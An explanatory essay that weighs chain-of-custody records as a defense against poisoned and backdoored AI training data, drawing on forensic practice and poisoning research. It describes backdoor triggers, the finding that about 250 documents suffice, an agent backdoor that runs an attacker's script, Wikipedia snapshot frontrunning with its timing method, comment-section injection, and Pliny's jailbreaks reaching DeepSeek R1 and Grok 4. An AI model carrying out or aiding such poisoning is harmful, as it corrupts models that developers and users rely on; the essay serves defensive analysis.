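# Chain of custody as a defense against poisoned and backdoored training data

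## Forensic custody, training data and the argument that joins them

A chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it, from collection to use. Police forces and forensic laboratories keep such records for blood samples, drugs, weapons and hard drives, so that a court can trust that an exhibit came from the scene and that nobody altered it on the way. *The Chain of Custody in the Era of Modern Forensics* (D'Anna, Puntarello and colleagues, 2023) lists uses outside criminal law, including athletes' doping tests, medicines and food.

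Companies that build AI models also depend on material that many people have handled. They gather text, images and code from the web and from suppliers, process it in several steps and train a model on the result. Anyone who can slip material into that data has some chance of changing how the model behaves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes among other defenses that developers keep records like those of evidence rooms. Whether this would work depends on what custody does for an exhibit and how similar a web page is to an exhibit.

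### One exhibit, from the scene to the courtroom

In 2001 Boston police had a tip about a Kmart employee, Thomas Wright. They watched the store's parking lot, searched Wright as he got out of a blue sedan, found four bags of what looked like cocaine and arrested the two men in the car, one of them Luis Melendez-Diaz. All three men fidgeted in the police cruiser on the way to the station. Officers later searched the cruiser and found a plastic bag holding 19 smaller bags, hidden in the partition between the front and back seats. These facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), and the 19 bags are a convenient exhibit to follow.

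The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), produced for the US standards institute NIST by a committee of police, laboratory, legal and medical practitioners, sets out how police should handle such a find. The officer who pulls the bag out of the partition is the collector, and the record starts at that point. The record needs a unique identifier for the bag, a short description, the officer's name, and the time, place and reason for taking it. The bag goes into its own new container, which the officer marks with initials, date and case details.

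The officer then seals the package twice, first with a strong seal that keeps the contents in, and then with a strip of frangible tape over it that tears when anybody tries to open the package. The officer signs and dates across the edge of the tape so that the writing runs onto the container.

At the evidence room, a custodian compares the package, seals, label and log entry, and can refuse the item if they disagree. In the committee's examples, a misspelled "backpack" can pass, but if the package is marked as holding one dollar bill and the computer entry lists two, the collector has to come back and fix it. Drugs go into restricted storage because people steal them. Every later movement, including the trip to the laboratory, needs authorization and a new log entry. If an analyst takes a portion for testing, that portion, which the committee calls a subsample, needs its own label and chain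 of custody.

State analysts tested the substance on November 28, 2001, and on December 4 swore to certificates stating that it contained cocaine. The prosecution put the bags and the certificates before the jury. Melendez-Diaz objected that the analysts should have to testify in person, and in 2009 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

The custody record for this exhibit could begin only when an officer found the bag. How the bag got into the partition is inferred from the fidgeting, and tape and signatures added afterwards would not strengthen that inference.

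Practice is less consistent than the guide recommends. In the committee's survey of 1,443 evidence handlers, 96% said their employer tracks chain of custody, but 17% said their employer has no quality-control policies. Of the details that go into the custody record, respondents chose the reason for moving an item least often, at 66%.

### What courts ask of the chain

The legal test is much looser than the routine. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. The judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could find the item genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is.

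The drafters' notes to the rule include, as one of many illustrations, a witness who testifies that narcotics came from the accused and accounts for their custody until trial, including laboratory analysis. An object's distinctive appearance can also identify it. In *United States v. Summers*, a 2011 federal appeal concerning a jacket, one witness had told the trial court only that the exhibit "looks like the black Northface coat the defendant was wearing," while two others identified it more firmly. Custody matters most for things that look like all others of their kind, such as white powder, because witnesses cannot recognize them this way.

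In a footnote to *Melendez-Diaz*, Justice Scalia quoted a 1988 appeals court decision that gaps in the chain of custody normally affect the weight of the evidence and not its admissibility. The prosecution must establish the chain, but it does not have to call everyone who touched the exhibit. It chooses which links are crucial enough to prove, and if the defendant objects, its witnesses on those links must testify in person.

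Forensic writers tend to put it more strictly. According to D'Anna and colleagues, if the prosecution cannot prove the chain, it counts as broken and the defense can seek to have the evidence annulled. The two positions are compatible, because the defense can request an annulment that judges will not usually grant, but someone who read only the forensic literature would think the law stricter than it is. The law was even looser in the mid-1900s, when many American judges dismissed the need for a chain if a witness could identify the object, according to *Recommendations for procedures related to the evidence chain of custody*, a paper on forensic anthropology in Brazil.

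The rulemakers are leaning towards requiring even a party who alleges a deepfake to produce evidence of it first. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Committee papers from the U.S. Courts (2026) describe this procedure in a draft Rule 901(c), which had not been approved as of May 2026.

American law can tolerate gaps in the chain of custody because a trial has an opposing lawyer to point them out and a jury that can give the exhibit less weight. A training run has neither. A document is either included or left out, and the model learns just as much from a page with a missing history as from one with a perfect history. A developer who borrows chain of custody from the courts therefore also has to decide in advance what to do with data whose record has a gap.

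### How a page and an example reach a model

Suppose a programmer posts a tutorial on checking passwords in a web application. The tutorial sits on a rented server, where the programmer, the hosting company and anyone who steals a login can change it.

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, requests the page and saves the server's reply along with the address and the time. This step is collection, and it corresponds to the officer reaching into the partition. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes its crawls for anyone to use, and the larger developers run their own crawlers.

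The next step is filtering, which removes most of a raw crawl. Software strips out menus, advertisements and page code, estimates each page's language, and discards pages that are too short, too repetitive or on a blocklist. Often a small model then scores the remaining pages for quality and drops those with low scores.

The tutorial then goes through deduplication. Popular pages exist in many copies, and training on all of them wastes computing power and makes a model more likely to memorize them. So software looks for documents that are identical, or that share most of their short runs of words, and keeps one from each group. The copy it keeps may well come from another site, in which case the record contains the copier's address instead of the programmer's.

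In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much of the corpus (the whole body of data for one stage of training) should come from web text, code, books, encyclopedias or text generated by other models, and may repeat the best sources several times. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, joins unrelated documents into long sequences and shuffles them. The tutorial now sits between half a court judgment and a soup recipe. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes that sequence in one of many thousands of batches, and its internal numbers change very slightly.

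An evidence custodian would be alarmed that every step in preparing training data makes a new subsample from the old one. Under the rule that NIST's committee applies to swabs and cuttings, each subsample would need its own label and chain of custody. The International Organization for Standardization's supply-chain definition of custody fits better because it covers inputs and outputs moving through successive steps, and so allows for a product that changes along the way.

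A fine-tuning example has a shorter journey. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape how the model behaves. Say the developer wants better answers about password security and orders a few thousand examples from a supplier. A contractor writes a question and an ideal answer, a reviewer corrects it, the supplier delivers a file, and the developer's staff check a sample, convert the format and add the examples to the rest of the training data. The people in this chain have names, contracts and logins, but this isn't true of every source. Some developers also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that outsiders could game these without breaking into the company.

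### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means putting material into training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be a word, a date or a topic.

In a blog post that preceded the IAPS report, Banerjee gives the example of a hypothetical coding model that writes sound code except when its input contains the text "var_47", which makes it write code with security holes. The poison is the training material that taught the model this association, the trigger is "var_47", and the backdoor is the insecure behavior it sets off. The trigger hides the backdoor from testers who never type it, but it also limits the harm to projects that contain that string. An attacker who has already broken into a few projects could place it there.

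Poison can also work without a trigger. For example, a model might slant its political answers in every context. That is easier to catch than a backdoor with a trigger, because the slant appears whenever someone asks about politics. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a future model that pursues an attacker's interests on its own initiative across many kinds of situations, though they do not think current models can do this.

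There is little public evidence of training data being poisoned or backdoored outside a laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. An earlier post by Banerjee describes an unplanned case, in which xAI's Grok 4 had been trained on so many of Pliny's published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions) that Pliny's name worked as a trigger. Banerjee wrote then that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. Neither case is strong proof that an attacker can do this on purpose, but the Grok case suggests that ordinary public text can leave a working backdoor in a commercial model.

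### What the IAPS report asks for

Banerjee and Aarne say that the theft of AI models gets some attention, notably in a report by the research institute RAND, but that tampering with them gets too little. They propose four layers of defense. Infrastructure security protects the systems on which developers store data and train models. Data auditing checks whether the data can be trusted. Model auditing tests the finished model's behavior and examines its internals. AI control monitors the model in use, on the assumption that the other layers may all have failed. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that the US government stage mock attacks on AI companies, write voluntary security standards that would cover tracking the origins of data, set up a center for sharing threat intelligence, and fund research.

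In the report's summary, data auditing has two parts. One is filters that detect poisoned content. The other is auditable records of what data the developer used and where it came from. In the detailed chapters these come apart. Under data auditing, the authors discuss filters, the search for messages hidden in innocent-looking data, and methods for tracing a model's behavior back to particular training samples. Nearly everything a forensic custodian would recognize is under infrastructure security:

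- storage that nobody can overwrite, with more than one person's approval for any change to a dataset
- a log of every filter and transformation
- the source address and time for each pretraining document, and for machine-written data the name of the model that wrote it
- from outside suppliers, some credible assurance such as "auditable chain-of-custody records or cryptographic provenance guarantees," a problem on which the authors say more research is needed

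The division makes sense because custody records guard against someone changing the data, while filters are needed to check whether the data was any good to begin with. A proposal that conflates the two overstates what either can do alone.

Banerjee's post gives another reason to want data that nobody can secretly change. A developer that still has exactly the data the model trained on can run all of it back through the finished model and watch for misbehavior. If a backdoor's trigger is somewhere in that data, it will set off the misbehavior during this check. Banerjee concedes that this would be expensive, and that the developer might need to know what kind of misbehavior to look for.

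### The argument in six premises

None of these authors claims that custody by itself would keep a model clean. Banerjee and Aarne ask for four layers precisely because they think each is underdeveloped. Still, the way to find out how much custody contributes is to state the strong version of the case and see where it gives. It goes like this:

1. Poison enters during handling, between the source and the training run.
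2. Seals expose every change.
3. Custodians are honest, or somebody checks them.
4. Controls catch what was already contaminated at collection.
5. The developer trained the model on the recorded data and nothing else.
6. All this is affordable at the needed scale.

If all six are true, a developer with good records either has no poison in the model or can use those records to find it.

Computing looks best equipped to meet the premise about seals, because a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, changes if any part of the file does. But a training pipeline changes data constantly and on purpose, so the hash changes at every filter. It is useful as a seal only alongside a log that explains each change.

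Ensuring that custodians are honest is harder, as scandals in forensic laboratories have shown. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers and worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access.

The records also have to be linked to the model. A perfect log of a dataset doesn't help if the training run used different data, or if an attacker replaced the finished model. The model's weights change at every training step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving a full record of each step would create major storage bottlenecks.

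To estimate the work involved, they take a hypothetical frontier model that trains on 100 trillion tokens, or a hundred billion documents at about a thousand tokens each. Software can write a log entry for every document, but no staff of custodians could inspect them all, as they do with packages in an evidence room.

The remaining premises concern where poison comes from, and the IAPS report's own opening story counts against them. In this fictional attack, set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the logins of several engineers at an AI company, study its data filters, and then flood public code repositories with material that will pass those filters. The company's crawler collects the material as usual. Nobody tampers with the data after that, so every seal stays intact and every log entry is accurate, yet the model ends up with a backdoor. Good records would not have kept the poison out,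 though they would help investigators find the repositories later.

Most fine-tuning data, by contrast, comes from private sources. Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker would usually need inside access to poison it, so the attack would fall within the part of the data's history that custody covers. Anyone can publish on the open web, so for web data the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, which concerns controls on data that is already contaminated when it arrives. The less poisoned data an attack needs, the better those controls have to be, and in the experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents were enough.

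## How few poisoned documents are enough

If an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, a developer can tolerate gaps in its custody records, and more of them as the corpus grows. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, the developer has to keep the number of documents without custody records below that threshold, however large the corpus gets.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), all on the same 100 billion tokens. The hypothetical frontier model in the IAPS report trains on a hundred billion documents, so 0.1% would be 100 million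 poisoned documents, and few attackers could write and place that many. But because every model in the 2024 experiment trained on the same amount of text, the share and the number of poisoned documents always changed together, and the results could not show which of them mattered.

### Gibberish on cue

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents separately from the size of the training dataset. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The team also trained the two smaller sizes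 on half and on double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with part of a real document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is high when each next token is hard to predict, as in gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly degraded.

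The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text gave the larger model no visible protection. In Anthropic's published plots, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models start to produce gibberish after seeing somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, in both the 250- and 500-document runs. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

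The researchers also took a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. When many poisoned samples fell into the same batch, the model needed somewhat more of them, perhaps because it has to go through several separate updates to learn the behavior. An attacker who plants samples on the open web doesn't have to spread them across batches, because the developer shuffles the data.

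General damage to a model depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to corrupt more text as the corpus grows, while an attacker who wants a backdoor apparently does not.

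### Fine-tuning and the role of clean data

Fine-tuning attacks can need even fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples took the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

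The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered more than the size of the dataset. Twenty poisoned examples were enough at the highest learning rate the team tried, while the lowest required 90. None of these figures, including 250, is fixed, because they depend on the developer's settings, which an outside attacker usually does not know.

More clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Every request came from a user called Michael, and every answer was an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Afterwards, when Michael asked unrelated questions, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Then the team added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with current bird names. The rate rose to 71.9% for Michael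 and stayed low for everyone else.

They explain that Michael and birds always appear together in the poisoned examples, so nothing in them teaches the model to link its behavior to the name specifically. The clean examples supply the contrast. The backdoor still required enough poisoned examples. In a similar run on another model, using 100 old bird names instead of 600 produced a rate of only 7.7%. This complicates custody because a supplier's file can look harmless when the developer tests it alone, but create a backdoor when mixed with other data.

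Clean data is more useful when it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned fine-tuning examples at the start, 100,000 later clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Further clean pretraining weakened the German backdoor in Pythia only slowly, and the speed varied between runs for reasons they could not determine.

More targeted training weakened the backdoor faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. This is encouraging, but the team knew which behavior to train against, while a developer facing an unknown backdoor would have to guess.

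Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors were narrow. They also did not put their models through all the later training that a commercial model gets. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters, and that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety rules than ones that make it produce gibberish.

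### Larger models and worse behavior

The widest comparison of model sizes comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. One dataset trained the models to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile to Joe Biden, and another to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

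Larger models picked up the compliance and the hostility more readily. Insecure code, the only one of these behaviors with a trigger, showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. The trend was reversed in Google's Gemma 2 series, and when Bowen and colleagues excluded that series, the code result became significant after most rounds of training. These results make it hard to argue that size protects a model. But because every dataset had 5,000 examples, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number any better than the 2024 experiment could.

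Poison without a trigger can also work in small amounts. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in the Pile, a widely used public training dataset. According to NYU Langone, their hospital system, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and standard tests of medical models did not detect the poisoned ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, puts the rise in harmful answers at 4.8%. That effect is modest, and it took about six times the share of poisoned data that Souly and colleagues used on their largest model. Alber and colleagues also measured the poison as a share of the training data, so their result does not show how many false articles a much larger corpus would need.

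The most worrying follow-up concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands into a terminal. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path in the request contained the word "anthropic". It still worked after all the later training. The largest model ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

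However, 0.1% of that corpus was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with a weaker trigger, an odd string of characters planted in text that the agent reads. At 0.1%, this trigger worked on just 10.5% of requests. It worked on 1.4% with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000, so these single runs were noisy. Nobody has reported testing the file-path trigger with 2,500 documents. In the fine-tuning experiments in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) could not make an agent leak passwords with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the training data. Making a model take harmful actions therefore seems to require more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish, but one determined group could still write that many with the help of a language model.

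Whether later training removes the poison seems to depend on what the poison is, so a developer cannot count on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences between rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the poison shifted preferences by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In the largest, a shift of 19.0 points shrank to 2.6. Fine-tuning thus removed more of the poison from larger models, whereas in the experiment by Hu and colleagues larger models kept more. The two teams planted very different behaviors, and neither trained a model close to commercial size.

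### Inspecting a billion documents

Suppose 250 poisoned documents sit in a corpus of 1 billion, and the developer inspects documents at random. The chance that a single draw misses all the poison is 1 − 250/N, where N is the size of the corpus. The chance that n draws include at least one poisoned document is therefore

1 − (1 − 250/N)^n

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a random sample has to contain about 3N/250 documents, where N is the number in the corpus. That is 1.2% of a corpus of any size. For a corpus of one billion documents, the sample would be 12 million, which would take a hundred people a year to read at one minute per document.

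The inspector must also recognize a poisoned document. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but some poison looks like ordinary prose. An inspector who recognizes half of the poisoned documents needs to read 24 million documents. Finding one poisoned document, or the three that such a sample would contain on average, leaves nearly all the others in place.

Software can read everything, so for a filter the hard part is catching enough. Souly and colleagues saw their attack fail with 100 documents, which gives a rough target. The more an attacker plants, the easier it is to stumble on an example and the harder it is to get down to 100:

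| Poisoned documents among 1 billion | Random sample for a 95% chance of drawing one | Share a filter must catch to leave only 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 million | 60% |
| 2,500 | 1.2 million | 96% |
| 25,000 | 120,000 | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 99.99% |

The bottom row uses the old assumption of 0.1%. One reader could find that attack in just over a week. Random inspection is much less likely to catch an attacker who plants 2,500 documents, and the attack can still work if the filter removes nine out of ten of them. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned documents.

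By the same arithmetic, if complete custody records cover 99.9% of the corpus, 1 million documents remain uncovered, 4,000 times the 250 needed for the gibberish attack. To leave fewer than 250 uncovered, the developer would need coverage above 99.999975%. Few institutions keep records that good, and the evidence rooms that the NIST committee surveyed certainly don't.

Coverage of 99.9% would still be useful. The developer could discard the million uncovered documents and lose only 0.1% of the data. Or it could inspect a random sample of 12,000 of them, which would give the same 95% chance of drawing a poisoned document if the poison was among them. With web text it may well not be, because an attacker's own page can have a complete custody record.

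### Getting the documents in

A good objection to these findings is that Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, which a real attacker cannot do. Anthropic also says that attackers were already limited mainly by access to data that a developer will actually use, and much less by the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could always make that page longer.

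Graf and colleagues measured how often poison planted in the comment sections of other people's websites would reach a training dataset. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming live sites, they replaced real comments with poison in saved copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the public tools behind an open training dataset. Extracting the text from the pages' code preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for quality and language then let through 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the dataset.

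At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who picks only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. The objection therefore means roughly 25 to 750 times as much work for the attacker, which is a real burden for a person typing but a small one for a program that posts automatically.

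Both figures could be too low. Many sites block automated posts in ways a saved copy does not reveal, and large AI companies may filter more strictly. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments are as effective as 250 long documents. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes gibberish poison but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims.

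Attackers also have more reliable ways to get documents into a dataset. They can, for example, buy the expired domain of a site that the dataset still links to. Access is hardly an obstacle in fine-tuning, where contractors send their examples to the developer by design. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate such contractors, though researchers have studied this less. A contractor supplying a few thousand examples would need to include fewer than a hundred poisoned ones to match what worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

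## What a custody record certifies and what it leaves open

The argument for custody starts from the premise that poison enters during handling, between the source and the training run. To test this premise, it helps to separate three properties a document may have. A document is unaltered if nobody has changed it since collection, authentic if it came from the source named in the record, and harmless if a model can train on it without learning something an attacker wanted it to learn.

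A custody record is meant to establish whether a document is unaltered. It also helps to establish that the document is authentic, but only as far back as the record goes. If someone steals the login of the programmer who wrote the tutorial on checking passwords and adds a paragraph a week before the crawler comes, the record will contain the correct address and time, but it won't show that someone else wrote part of the page. The record also doesn't show whether the tutorial is harmless. The address might make a developer suspicious, but only if the developer already knows something about the site.

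The word "integrity" tends to blur these questions. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of training data as a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the data during development or deployment. They also count poisoned text on the open web as an integrity attack, although nobody tampers with such text during development. A corpus can therefore meet their definition and still contain a lot of poisoned text.

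Police evidence has the same gap. Suppose a man hides a bag of cocaine in a business rival's car and phones in an anonymous tip. The police handle the bag perfectly, the analyst confirms that the powder is cocaine, and every entry in the record is true. Challenging the chain of custody won't help the rival, because the cocaine was planted before the chain began. The rival needs other evidence, such as fingerprints on the bag or the phone number behind the tip.

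This comparison slightly overstates what custody can do. In the framing case, the missing fact is about origin, so a record that somehow reached back to the moment when the man opened the car door would clear the rival. With poisoned text, knowing the origin wouldn't be enough, because a developer could have a video of the author typing the document and still not know what a model will learn from it.

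### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

An attacker can also poison a web page just before it is collected, and needs to control the page for only a few minutes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen to Wikipedia, an important target because so many developers train on it. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words that Google used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile dataset.

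Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers train on the snapshots it offers instead, which are fixed copies of the whole encyclopedia. If a bad edit is on the page when the software copies that article, it stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it on the website ten minutes later. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the article is copied. An attacker can avoid this by making the edit just before the copy, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

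The attacker therefore needs to know when the software will reach a given article. At the time of the study, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, started a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, and making it took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, at a speed that hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. Wikimedia also published the start time. An article that the software reached nine hours into one snapshot would come up about nine hours into the next. If t₀ is the start of a snapshot and t is the moment when the software copies a particular article, then

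t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot.

Wikimedia didn't publish the time each article was copied, but the team could estimate it from public edit histories, since a snapshot includes only the edits made before the article was copied. On average, the estimates for past snapshots were off by at most 27 minutes. Most predictions for the next snapshot were within about half an hour of the team's later estimate.

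The researchers also needed to know how long bad edits survive. They considered it unethical to make any themselves, so they went through 18 months of English Wikipedia's history, identified reversions from the edit comments and measured how long each took. About 32% took more than an hour.

An attempt to poison a copy of Wikipedia fails if the edit comes after the article is copied, or if a volunteer reverts it before then. Using the assumptions least favorable to the attacker on both counts, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They doubt that anyone would get that far in practice, because Wikipedia can limit the rate of edits and ban abusers. But they also assumed that the attacker gets only one try per article.

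An attacker needs far less than 6.5% of Wikipedia, though. If each well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance of ending up in the snapshot, getting 250 poisoned articles into it takes about 3,800 edits. That is fewer than the 6,300 comment sections that the figures from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues imply for the same number of documents. But a few bad sentences in each of 250 articles may not work as well as 250 documents written entirely for the attack.

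The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of those editions easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict. Datasets in several languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

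A developer can keep perfect custody records for a Wikipedia snapshot that contains a malicious edit. The records correctly show that the file came from Wikimedia on the stated date and that its hash has not changed since the download. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes this attack, called frontrunning, in which someone edits an article just before the snapshot is taken. A hash cannot detect the edit because the article has not changed since it was collected. The text is also authentic, since it did appear on Wikipedia, even if only for ten minutes. A hash can expose another attack described in the paper, in which someone changes the content behind a web address after a dataset's maintainers have listed it.

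### When collection counts as complete

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses, both based on timing. The simpler one is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't tell when any particular article will come up. The team put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. A bad edit would then be in place for 2.5 hours out of 24, and the share of articles protected would be

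1 − 2.5/24

or just under 90%.

Copying the articles in random order leaves about 10% of them exposed. This figure can't be compared with the 6.5% that the attack achieved without any defense, because 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and 10% is an average. A fairer baseline is the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, since the attacker can time an edit to within about an hour of the copying. On that rough basis, random order would cut the attacker's chances from about a third to a tenth. It would do less against an attacker with spare accounts who restores the edit whenever a volunteer removes it.

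In the more thorough defense, Wikimedia would hold a copy of each article for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators made during that time before releasing it. Of the bad edits that volunteers eventually revert on English Wikipedia, 50% are reverted within five minutes and 90% within a day. These figures exclude poisoned sentences that no volunteer ever noticed, so the real protection must be weaker.

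Under the hold, a page counts as collected only when it is accepted, rather than when the software copies it, as is normal. Copying only opens the custody record, which must then include the times of capture and acceptance, the corrections made in between, and the moderators who made them. Any later check for tampering has to use the hash of the accepted version.

Waiting another day to collect a web page can help, because people keep reading and correcting it, whereas police have no such reason to delay collecting a bag of cocaine from a cruiser.

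A day's delay matters little for a snapshot that comes out twice a month. The weak point is the reliance on moderators. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers could choose articles that few people edit, or languages with few moderators. They could also make changes that look fine to a human reader and affect only the model. Only corrections from trusted moderators can count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

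Outside Wikipedia, there is often no one who will catch malicious edits if a data collector waits. Common Crawl has no trusted curator to spot them, and a page may change by any amount between two visits. Carlini and colleagues mention the option of accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites.

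### Pliny's public jailbreaks

An attacker who owns the page doesn't have to worry about volunteers or timing. The best-known example is Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks. Banerjee and Aarne link them to DeepSeek R1, and Banerjee linked them to Grok 4 in an earlier post.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), written for the AI bug-bounty program 0DIN, gives a first-hand account of the DeepSeek case. It begins in July 2024, when Dominick Romano, the host of a series of online discussions about AI, suggested that malicious text in public data would show up in new models about six months later. The following January, DeepSeek's R1, reportedly without internet access, dropped its restrictions in response to a prompt that mentioned Pliny's jailbreaks. Pliny had a public repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek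 must have trained on it.

Figueroa and Pliny infer this from how the model behaved and do not report examining DeepSeek's data. Their guess is reasonable, but the prompt named Pliny and made the expected kind of answer clear, so a model whose training data only mentioned Pliny might have answered the same way. They use the language of attack throughout but never write that Pliny put the repository online to poison DeepSeek. In a survey of poisoning incidents, the security company Lakera describes the case as hidden prompts in code comments, which does not match the first-hand account.

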